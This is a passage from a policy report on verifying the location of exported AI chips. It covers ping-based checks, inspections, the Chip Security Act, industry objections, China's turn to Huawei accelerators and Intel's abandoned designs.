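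A landmark can check only the chips it has on record, so IAPS suggests combining the scheme with a central register of chips. A register would help because, as Avellar notes, timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and many smuggled chips probably leave the legal supply chain at that stage. With a register, an official could at least see that a chip sold in March had not responded to any landmark by June.

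### Keys, copies and fingerprints

The timing of a reply shows how far away the responding machine is, but only the signature shows that the machine is the chip being tracked. Ping-based verification therefore depends on keeping the chip's private key secret.

Suppose a smuggler runs an accelerator in Shenzhen and leaves a cheap computer beside the landmark in Singapore. If the computer has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen for signing, the reply takes at least 17 milliseconds, which is too slow to pass. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's private key and copied it to the computer, the computer can sign the challenge itself, and the landmark wrongly records the genuine chip as being in Singapore.

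Extracting a key usually requires opening the chip's package, and Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand that. Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one, unless a flaw in the firmware exposed many keys at once. The work is probably too much trouble for a small trader with a few servers, but a government that wanted tens of thousands of chips might think it worthwhile.

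In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. No two chips are exactly alike, so in principle a verifier could use small differences in their behaviour as a fingerprint. An attacker who extracts a key from a chip can copy it in seconds, but to copy a fingerprint they would have to imitate the behaviour of a particular chip. In small-scale tests, Tee and Happel's proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

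That result is promising, but a small test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on millions of chips. A method that makes no mistakes in 100 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, or 30,000 wrong identifications in a million chips. Fingerprints would also have to stay stable as chips heat up and age. And the verifier would have to tie the measurement to the timed reply, because otherwise a smuggler could take the fingerprint from the chip in Shenzhen and the fast reply from the computer in Singapore. Even so, fingerprinting fits the case for using existing features very well, because it might work on accelerators made without a protected key.

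### Inspections and the CSET comparison

Inspectors can check any accelerator, whatever its design or manufacturer, and they do not need to see every chip. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 accelerators and 500 are missing. An inspector who picks 60 at random from the register and asks to see them has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing, because 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.05. If only 100 are missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. The main expense is repeatedly sending trained people to data centres around the world.

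Inspectors do have to go back, because the smuggler in Malaysia described earlier shipped the chips to China after passing an inspection. Announcing visits in advance also makes them less reliable, since the owner can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating equipment out.

CSET's October 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of inspections with the alternatives. The authors reviewed five categories of method:

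- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, guessing a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and ping-based verification

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria, as Feldgoise told Tavenner. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar rates video somewhat more favourably. An auditor who directs a live walk through a data centre costs much less than one who flies there, but the operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the footage.

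The CSET study then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed. For each scenario, it modelled both methods' costs and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

Comparisons this large are rarely so one-sided, but the result makes sense given the costs. A visit costs about the same whether or not the inspector finds anything, while one more ping costs almost nothing. The result ranks the two methods but does not show that pings would catch most smuggled chips. Any such model also needs an assumption about how many smugglers will defeat the checks, and we have no record to base that assumption on because no government has yet required the checks.

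Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and that while the extra cost would deter some smugglers, exactly how much is unknowable. CSET expects verification to give BIS more leads and raise smugglers' costs, but does not expect any system to stop smuggling completely. It recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

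Avellar arrives at a similar arrangement, in which pings would be the first line of detection and an anomaly would trigger a video check or a visit. This order seems right because the two methods fail in different ways. Someone who has copied a key can send false responses to a landmark indefinitely, but cannot show an inspector a chip that is in another country.

The visits still require staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar does not think even that would give the agency all the resources it needs. IAPS would like exporters or accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, but no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

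### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn this approach into law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, co-sponsored it in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced covered chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090. These categories cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and are based on performance rather than brand name, so a new accelerator that is fast enough falls under the rule as soon as someone exports it. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

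The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, and it can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The options include ping-based verification and periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department decides which to require and needs to require only one.

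The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This requirement in effect directs the department to features that chips already have, and it means the bill does not depend on any particular design staying popular. If buyers switched to an accelerator with no usable key, the department could require audits for it.

This flexibility means that "periodic" audits could be visits on a fixed schedule, but Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter ones. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not start until December 2027. The requirement also seems to exclude chips that are already abroad and stay with their present owners, because it applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands.

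Nothing in *The Chip Security Act* requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that supports the bill. Supporters wrote the clause partly in answer to warnings about backdoors. A chip that fails its location check would therefore keep working normally, unlike one whose offline licence has run out. The law's effect would depend entirely on what officials and exporters did with the information. The Center for AI Safety adds that on-site audits would suit data centres that keep their machines off the internet, and that companies, not the government, would do the checking.

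In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The House and Senate would still have to agree on a final text.

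Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of 4 December 2026, the bill's final text was due within days and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

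It will probably pass, since Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But negotiators can still change the wording. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster that the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

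Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he is a sponsor of the bill, he says that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But Nvidia had already introduced software that does much of what the association doubted.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers use the free, open-source software to see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and check their integrity with cryptography (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It assesses location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States. Nvidia will also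 continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chips or any penalty for operators that refuse. It also reports that, according to Nvidia, the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the company's two latest generations. Gu and colleagues showed that the older H100 can also produce signed attestation reports, so the limit seems to come from Nvidia's support rather than the chip's capabilities. Even a method that uses existing circuits therefore depends on the manufacturer supporting each chip model.

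Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips, from Nvidia and other makers, in Epoch AI's count, and less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The new requirement will raise the total. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia also have a commercial reason to join, because Nvidia reportedly makes monitoring a condition of official partner status there (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly use the software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

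These incentives work on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A shell company that orders one batch through a reseller and disappears has no such incentive to leave the software running. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to the Senate as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling, but he conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone.

So the association was probably wrong about feasibility, at least for Nvidia's recent chips. But it still has a point about testing, because software that honest customers use to manage their own equipment has not had to withstand deliberate deception.

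### What a location does not show

A Chinese company can use an accelerator without smuggling it, by renting one in Malaysia over the internet. The chip stays where the exporter said it would be and passes every check. Scott raised this in his opening statement on 3 December, citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Critics of the Chip Security Act had made a similar point in May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with links to China.

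This is a strong argument against relying on location alone, but it gives little reason not to check location. A government can still cut off access to rented chips because the hardware stays outside China, whereas a smuggled chip is permanently lost. If location checks made smuggling harder, however, more buyers would presumably rent, and the checks would cover less of the problem than they do now.

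Avellar deals with this by separating three things that an export rule may need to establish: where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Timing and inspections help with the location. Exporters can check the users by searching company records for hidden owners, but this works mainly before a sale and does not monitor anyone afterwards. They can check the use by comparing what a customer says it will do with its actual business. For example, a company with no history in AI that orders 2,000 accelerators would deserve a closer look. The checks on users and use do not involve the chip, so a change in the accelerator market would hardly affect them.

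The US government has begun to regulate chip renting directly. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 tightened controls on sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Overseas data centres also need one if they supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, a measure used in export rules (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Nvidia reportedly now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips.

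To enforce that limit, officials need to know who rents each chip and how much capacity they use. A cloud company could rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and report only 700, and all 2,000 would still answer pings from the right place. Its billing records might reveal the difference, if an auditor could see and trust them.

Location also does not reveal what a chip computes. The same accelerator in the same rack could be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. A regulator with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could use a perfect location system to count the chips an operator had in one place and calculate the most they could have computed in a month. To find out how much of that computation went into a particular model, the regulator would need metering, access to the operator's records or the operator's word.

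## The case against mandatory chip controls

Nvidia, the main US chip trade association and several think tanks oppose laws that would require hardware controls on AI chips. Most accept export controls in some form, but would rather the government hire more enforcement staff and vet customers better. They make three arguments: controls give attackers a new target, a law written around today's chips could hold back later designs, and buyers who distrust controlled chips will turn to suppliers the law does not cover. The argument about buyers matters most for durability because, if it is right, requiring controls would reduce the share of chips that have them.

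### A new point of attack

In Nvidia's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring down the whole system, but anyone who learned to operate a kill switch could turn off every chip that had one. Nvidia's GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers, so the harm would extend beyond AI companies.

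Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that governments and industry worked together to remove. Both arose from features meant to make processors faster, and designers overlooked them for years. They also support his case because a new security circuit could easily contain a similar mistake, and its maker could not replace the circuit after selling the chip.

His other precedent is the Clipper chip, a failed encryption chip from the 1990s. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could decrypt calls, and researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system. Location checks are less like Clipper, because the chip signs a random number and reveals nothing about its owner's data. A processor that inspects everything an accelerator does is much closer, and so is a licensing scheme in which one authority holds the keys for millions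 of chips.

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, also objects to location checks. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), it identifies two new targets for attackers. One is the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip that protects data from the host computer and holds the attestation keys. The other is the network of landmark servers.

Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that compared tracking methods, considered three ways for a chip to sign a reply. Software signing is the cheapest but least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure but cannot cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise, which R Street calls the least bad option. R Street argues that connecting the trusted environment to a network would defeat the purpose of isolating it.

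That probably overstates the problem. During attestation, the chip already signs a message it receives through the host computer, and a location check could work the same way without giving the protected area its own network connection. But the check would need new firmware in one of the most sensitive parts of the chip, and a mistake in that code would affect every chip that installed the update.

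CSET estimated that a global system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers. An attacker could flood a landmark with traffic until it stopped responding, or slow its replies by interfering with the network. Losing one of only 39 landmarks could leave a whole region without a nearby server, while a system of 500 would be less affected by each loss but have more machines to protect. Slowing the replies could make an honest data centre look suspicious, but it could not help a smuggler pass the check.

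The records could also be a target. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist, warned in Tech Policy Press that tracking could do more to reveal sensitive locations than to protect them. A list showing which building holds which chips would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, even though large data centres are hard to hide.

Advocates reply that the danger depends on what the control can do. Attackers who took over the landmarks could falsify locations and perhaps learn where chips are, but they could not stop a chip from working. Destroying the only copies of a licensing key, however, would stop every chip once its allowance ran out. Reber's argument is therefore much stronger against licences and off-switches than against location checks. When he wrote, the Chip Security Act still left room for kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand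 For Backdoors in AI Chips*, but the later version does not require them.

Advocates also point out that manufacturers already restrict what customers can do with their hardware. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, gives two examples. Apple's iPhone hardware is meant to stop users from installing apps from outside the App Store, and Nvidia limited how fast some of its GPUs could mine cryptocurrency to leave more for gamers. Nvidia also holds the keys that sign its firmware. Anyone who stole them could sign malicious firmware for a huge number of chips, although they would still have to get it installed. The keys are therefore already a single point of failure, and the practical question is how much risk a new control would add.

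Advocates propose making the more ambitious designs open to public inspection. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that anyone could audit the design of a FlexHEG guarantee processor. An audit should find some flaws before attackers do, but it does little to prevent legitimate keyholders from misusing their keys.

Reber accepts optional software that the user controls, such as tools for monitoring a GPU's condition. Nvidia's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes the distinction between optional and mandatory software harder to maintain. The tool still cannot switch off a chip, so Nvidia has not broken its main promise, but it has accepted that a seller may insist on monitoring.

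### Rules written for today's chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objected in March to "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and to rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law. Nvidia's tracking software has weakened the claim that such features are infeasible. The objection to legislating early, however, would stand even if every feature worked perfectly on current chips.

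Suppose a rule adopted in 2027 requires every accelerator to sign location challenges with its own key. In 2030 a company designs a module in which 16 computing chips share one security processor. The module may be just as easy to track, but it does not comply with the rule. The company must either add 15 unnecessary signing circuits or ask for an exemption. If the exemption takes a year, the company may choose a more conventional design. The original module would then never be built, so nobody would see what the rule had prevented.

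New companies would probably find it harder to comply with mandatory chip controls than Nvidia would. Nvidia already has a root of trust, signed firmware and servers for checking them, and can spread the cost over millions of chips. A start-up with one product would have to build all of these before it could export. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour hardware mechanisms, list the variety of chip designs and networks as an open problem, along with cost and the time needed to deploy at scale.

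A mandate that froze chip design would be more durable, because fewer new kinds of chip would appear and the control would carry over more easily from one generation to the next. But this durability is a poor reason to want such a mandate, since buyers would get slower or more expensive computing.

Laws are also harder to revise than firmware. In *The Export Control Cascade—Part 1* (2026), R Street argues that Congress responds to the side effects of one export control by adding another. After the original chip restrictions, smugglers moved chips to China, Chinese companies rented them abroad, and foreign firms kept selling China equipment to make its own chips. The Chip Security Act is meant to address the smuggling, and separate bills address the rentals and equipment sales. R Street would prefer Congress to examine and amend the earlier rules, and objects that putting the Act into the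 annual defence bill lets it avoid proper scrutiny. This history suggests that if the Act has mistakes, Congress may add another law before correcting them.

The usual reply is that a law can specify a result and leave the method open. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS list the properties a chip needs to qualify for looser export limits, and let companies find ways to provide them. The agency would not have to assume that technology will stay as it is today. Because some mechanisms may need years of research, the paper suggests phasing in the requirements, with exporters regularly reporting whether their chips still comply. Companies that did not want to take part could keep selling under the ordinary rules.

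This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because someone still has to write a test for each property, and those tests would influence chip design. Export rules based on performance already do, as when Nvidia made slower chips for China to stay under the thresholds. But a rule requiring that exporters be able to detect that a chip has moved abroad leaves designers far more freedom than one requiring a particular signing circuit.

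The Chip Security Act is closer to the flexible kind, since it leaves the choice of method open. But the text Rehman quotes gives opponents some support, because it requires the techniques to be feasible "on such date of enactment". On a strict reading, a law passed in December 2026 could tie the Commerce Department to the techniques feasible then, even after better ones appeared. The department might well read the phrase more loosely, and Congress could remove the doubt by deleting it.

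### Buyers with somewhere else to go

The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that rushed requirements could undermine global trust in American chips. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that tracking would raise doubts about American technology and push away countries that the US wants as customers. It recommends giving BIS more money and staff instead. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology industry group, adds that badly designed controls could speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and so make export controls less effective over time.

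Jensen Huang has made a broader version of this argument about sales to China. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was objecting to limits on sales, which differ from controls on the chips themselves. A sales ban forces customers to look elsewhere, whereas customers facing a tracking requirement can still buy the chips, and will leave only if they dislike the tracking enough to accept chips that are slower, more expensive or harder to program.

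A customer who wants a chip without the control also has to find one. AMD, Google and Amazon would fall under the same US rules as Nvidia, so the realistic alternatives are Chinese. Suppose buyers outside China install 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, all the American ones carry the control, and Chinese companies can export only 300,000. Even if buyers dislike the control, it would still cover at least 97% of that year's new chips. They could keep using older chips without it for longer, but not indefinitely.

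A buyer worried about secret access by the American government also has some reason to worry about Chinese chips. If governments adopted rebuilding.tech's proposal, a country that currently struggles to get American accelerators might benefit from a chip control.

American industry is divided too. In June 2026 a group of companies signed a letter in favour of the Chip Security Act, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply, a signatory that sells location checks, called better checks a win for both security and industry. It has a commercial interest in the bill, and its support shows little about how foreign buyers would react.

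### How China moved away from Nvidia

China is the obvious place to look for evidence because its government has publicly questioned the security of American chips and its companies have switched to domestic ones on a large scale.

In 2025 the US lifted its restrictions on the H20, a slower accelerator Nvidia designed for China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 gave anyone backdoor access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did, and Reber's statement followed. The summons came within about three months of the introduction of the Chip Security Act. No law required a backdoor or tracking device in the H20, so it seems a government can raise the issue over the mere possibility of one.

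The next dispute, described in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), was over the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved customers after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and the US eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This time Beijing held back the chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China, although several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

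Those companies clearly wanted the chips. In the quarter to July, licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre sales, according to the Chinese business article *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly, "Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell"; Huxiu, 2026). In the next quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the same generation, at least two and a half times as much. In November, Nvidia announced without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping them and left such sales out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

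Chinese chipmakers grew quickly over the same period. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. By June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator company, were on course to dominate the country's AI servers, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. In October Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Huawei's Ascend accelerators had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. Huxiu notes that he relied on Huawei's own data and gave no market share or method. But his claim fits the other reports, including ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

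Software has made it easier to move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, released tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for both, so they have less code to rewrite. In December 2026 the company said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This does not show that Ascend can replace Nvidia for everything, because answering users' questions is usually less demanding than training a frontier model. Shared tools also make it easier to switch back to Nvidia if supplies return.

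### Too few Chinese chips to export

Huawei cannot make enough accelerators even for China. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out by August 2026 and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers including DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues.

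Huxiu attributes China's shortage of AI chips to three causes. High-bandwidth memory is scarce and expensive, the country's most advanced production lines cannot supply enough chips for both phones and AI, and its foundries still lack the newest lithography machines, which domestic companies are trying to develop. Quoted prices for Huawei's Ascend 950DT rose by 20–50% in two months, and the cheaper 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. CSIS reports that Huawei has also relied on foreign manufacturing in the past, allegedly getting more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

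The effect is visible in the computing capacity of Chinese data centres. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The main constraint is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing for the same energy.

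Exports have suffered as a result. In mid-September 2026, Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that within days the company had paused its global rollout because demand at home exceeded supply. Xu confirmed that Huawei does not plan a full expansion abroad for now.

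A buyer in Malaysia or Egypt who refused American tracking in 2026 would therefore have had great difficulty finding a Chinese alternative in large numbers. This is a good answer to the claim that mandates would quickly drive away customers, but it could become weaker. Huawei plans to start selling the Ascend 960 in 2027, and Chinese companies are trying to expand production. A control that takes several years to reach most chips might arrive just as buyers gain a real choice.

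### Cause or coincidence

No mandate for chip controls was in force during China's switch, so the switch is hard to blame on them. At most, the prospect of a mandate contributed.

Two other causes were US export restrictions, which meant Chinese companies needed substitutes whether or not they trusted Nvidia, and China's existing effort to replace foreign chips. The two reinforce each other. Associated Press' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) describes China pursuing self-reliance as the restrictions cut it off from leading chips and chipmaking machines. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that being largely shut out of China's data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers.

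Washington allowed sales of the H200 and Beijing blocked most of them, so export bans alone do not explain the dispute. Reuters attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. The same motive could explain the regulator's questioning over the H20, since a security inquiry is a convenient way to discourage purchases. The regulator may also have been sincerely worried about security. Either motive would have led it to act in much the same way, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which mattered more.

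The behaviour of Chinese companies is more informative. They bought billions of dollars' worth of H200s when they could, and smugglers found buyers for hundreds of thousands of other restricted chips. They also rented chips in overseas data centres, which supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms before the US tightened its rules in November 2026, according to an estimate reported by Kok and colleagues. A company that rents an accelerator in Malaysia lets the operator physically control the machine and turn it off, which exposes the company to far more interference than a location check would. If Chinese developers accepted that risk to get Nvidia chips, distrust of the hardware was probably not their main reason for using Ascend.

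Unreliable supply was probably a large part of it. A company planning a data centre for the next three years needs to know it can keep buying the same kind of chip. Tan Kong Yam, an emeritus economics professor in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China's main lesson was not to depend on the goodwill of American business leaders. Some on-chip controls would make this fear worse. An export ban can stop the next delivery, but a renewable licence would also let a government disable accelerators the customer had already bought and installed. A location check without a shutdown function would not add that risk, so it makes sense to judge buyers' likely reactions to the two features separately.

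So China's experience supports O'Bagy's general warning about export controls more than the specific claim that mandated tracking drives buyers away. Charles Wessner similarly concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. China is also an unusual customer, because the controls are aimed at it and its government can tell companies what to buy.

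### What other buyers could show

Better evidence would come from countries that can buy American chips freely and are not trying to build a complete chip industry of their own. If tracking puts off buyers, orders there should fall after it becomes compulsory, even if supply and prices stay the same. If export bans drive buyers away instead, orders should hold up wherever sales remain unrestricted. If China switched mostly because of industrial policy, buyers elsewhere should show little interest in Ascend chips unless they are good value.

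This is hard to test in Southeast Asia now, because the new US licensing rule and Nvidia's monitoring requirement came within weeks of each other. At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in the region, and banks have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues. A Malaysian operator that bought Ascend chips next year might do so because it couldn't get Nvidia's, or because it wanted to keep a Chinese tenant that US rules no longer let it serve with American hardware.

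A cleaner comparison would use countries where the monitoring requirement applies but the new licensing rule does not. Researchers could compare the same companies before and after the requirement, and compare cloud firms that must accept monitoring with other buyers in the same country that don't have to. Tender documents would also help, especially any in which a buyer cites tracking as a reason for rejecting an American bid.

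Sales figures alone would mislead while Huawei has so little to export, because a buyer who would prefer an untracked chip but cannot get one looks the same in the data as a buyer who does not care. Waiting lists, provisional orders and requests for quotes from Chinese suppliers would reveal more about demand, as would second-hand prices. If two otherwise identical accelerators sold for different amounts because only one could report its location, the gap would roughly measure how much buyers disliked the control. Smugglers would also pay extra for the untracked chip, so the researchers would need sales to buyers with no plausible reason to divert it.

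## Accelerators that were cancelled or abandoned

A control on a chip depends on the chip's maker long after the sale, because the maker signs the firmware and often runs the servers that check it. Makers abandon AI accelerators fairly often. Since 2020, Intel has dropped three designs and Tesla has ended two chip projects, one of which it later revived. Graphcore, a British chip company once valued at nearly $3 billion, has been sold. Nobody has a full list of the designs that companies started, so these cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they show why companies abandon accelerators and what happens to the chips.

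### Intel's changes of direction

Intel has spent about a decade trying to build a rival to Nvidia's GPUs. In 2016 it bought the start-up Nervana Systems for a reported $408 million, according to CRN's *Intel Axes Nervana AI Chips In Favor Of Habana Labs*. In November 2019, after long delays, Intel launched two accelerators under the Nervana name, the NNP-T for training models and the NNP-I for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). A month later it paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, a start-up that already had chips for both jobs.

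Intel dropped Nervana at the end of January 2020, two months after the launch (WikiChip Fuse, *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch*). The company told CRN that it had listened to customers, and that having one hardware design and one set of software would let its engineers work together. Habana's chips also seem to have been better. In benchmark tests cited by DCD, one Habana Goya chip from 2018 outperformed two NNP-I chips that Intel had not yet released.

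Work on the NNP-T stopped immediately. The server maker Supermicro had expected its machines with eight NNP-Ts to be available in mid-2020, so the chip probably never reached general sale. The NNP-I was further along, and Intel promised to deliver and support the discontinued chip for customers who had already committed to it, according to AnandTech's *Intel Whittles Down AI Portfolio, Folds Nervana in Favor of Habana*.

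Habana's Gaudi line lasted longer but sold poorly. Intel hoped for $500 million of Gaudi sales in 2024, but in October its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told investors that it would miss the target. Gaudi 3's replacement, Falcon Shores, was due in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2025 Intel decided to use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip, "based on industry feedback" (Holthaus and Zinsner, 2025, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). Holthaus and Zinsner, the interim chief executives, also admitted to investors that Intel had no meaningful part in the cloud AI market, and reported a charge for Gaudi inventory. Michelle Johnston Holthaus added that Gaudi had taught Intel that customers want a complete rack of equipment and not just the silicon, according to The Stack. Intel plans to offer such a rack with a later chip, Jaguar Shores.

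*Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel was still selling Gaudi 3 and supporting Gaudi 2 in October 2026. But Intel's new accelerators are GPUs based on Xe, the design family behind its graphics chips. The first is Crescent Island, an inference chip that Intel planned to send to customers for testing in the second half of 2026. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes an air-cooled 350-watt card with 160 gigabytes of memory, and says that other manufacturers can build own-brand cards with up to 480. The chip's peak speed is 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. That is about two-thirds of the figure for an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

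A regulator who had worked with Intel on a control since 2019 would have dealt with one company but at least three unrelated chip designs. The firmware part of the control would probably have needed rewriting for each new design. Crescent Island could add another complication if owners of cards sold under other brands have to get firmware updates from the card's manufacturer.

### Tesla's two cancellations

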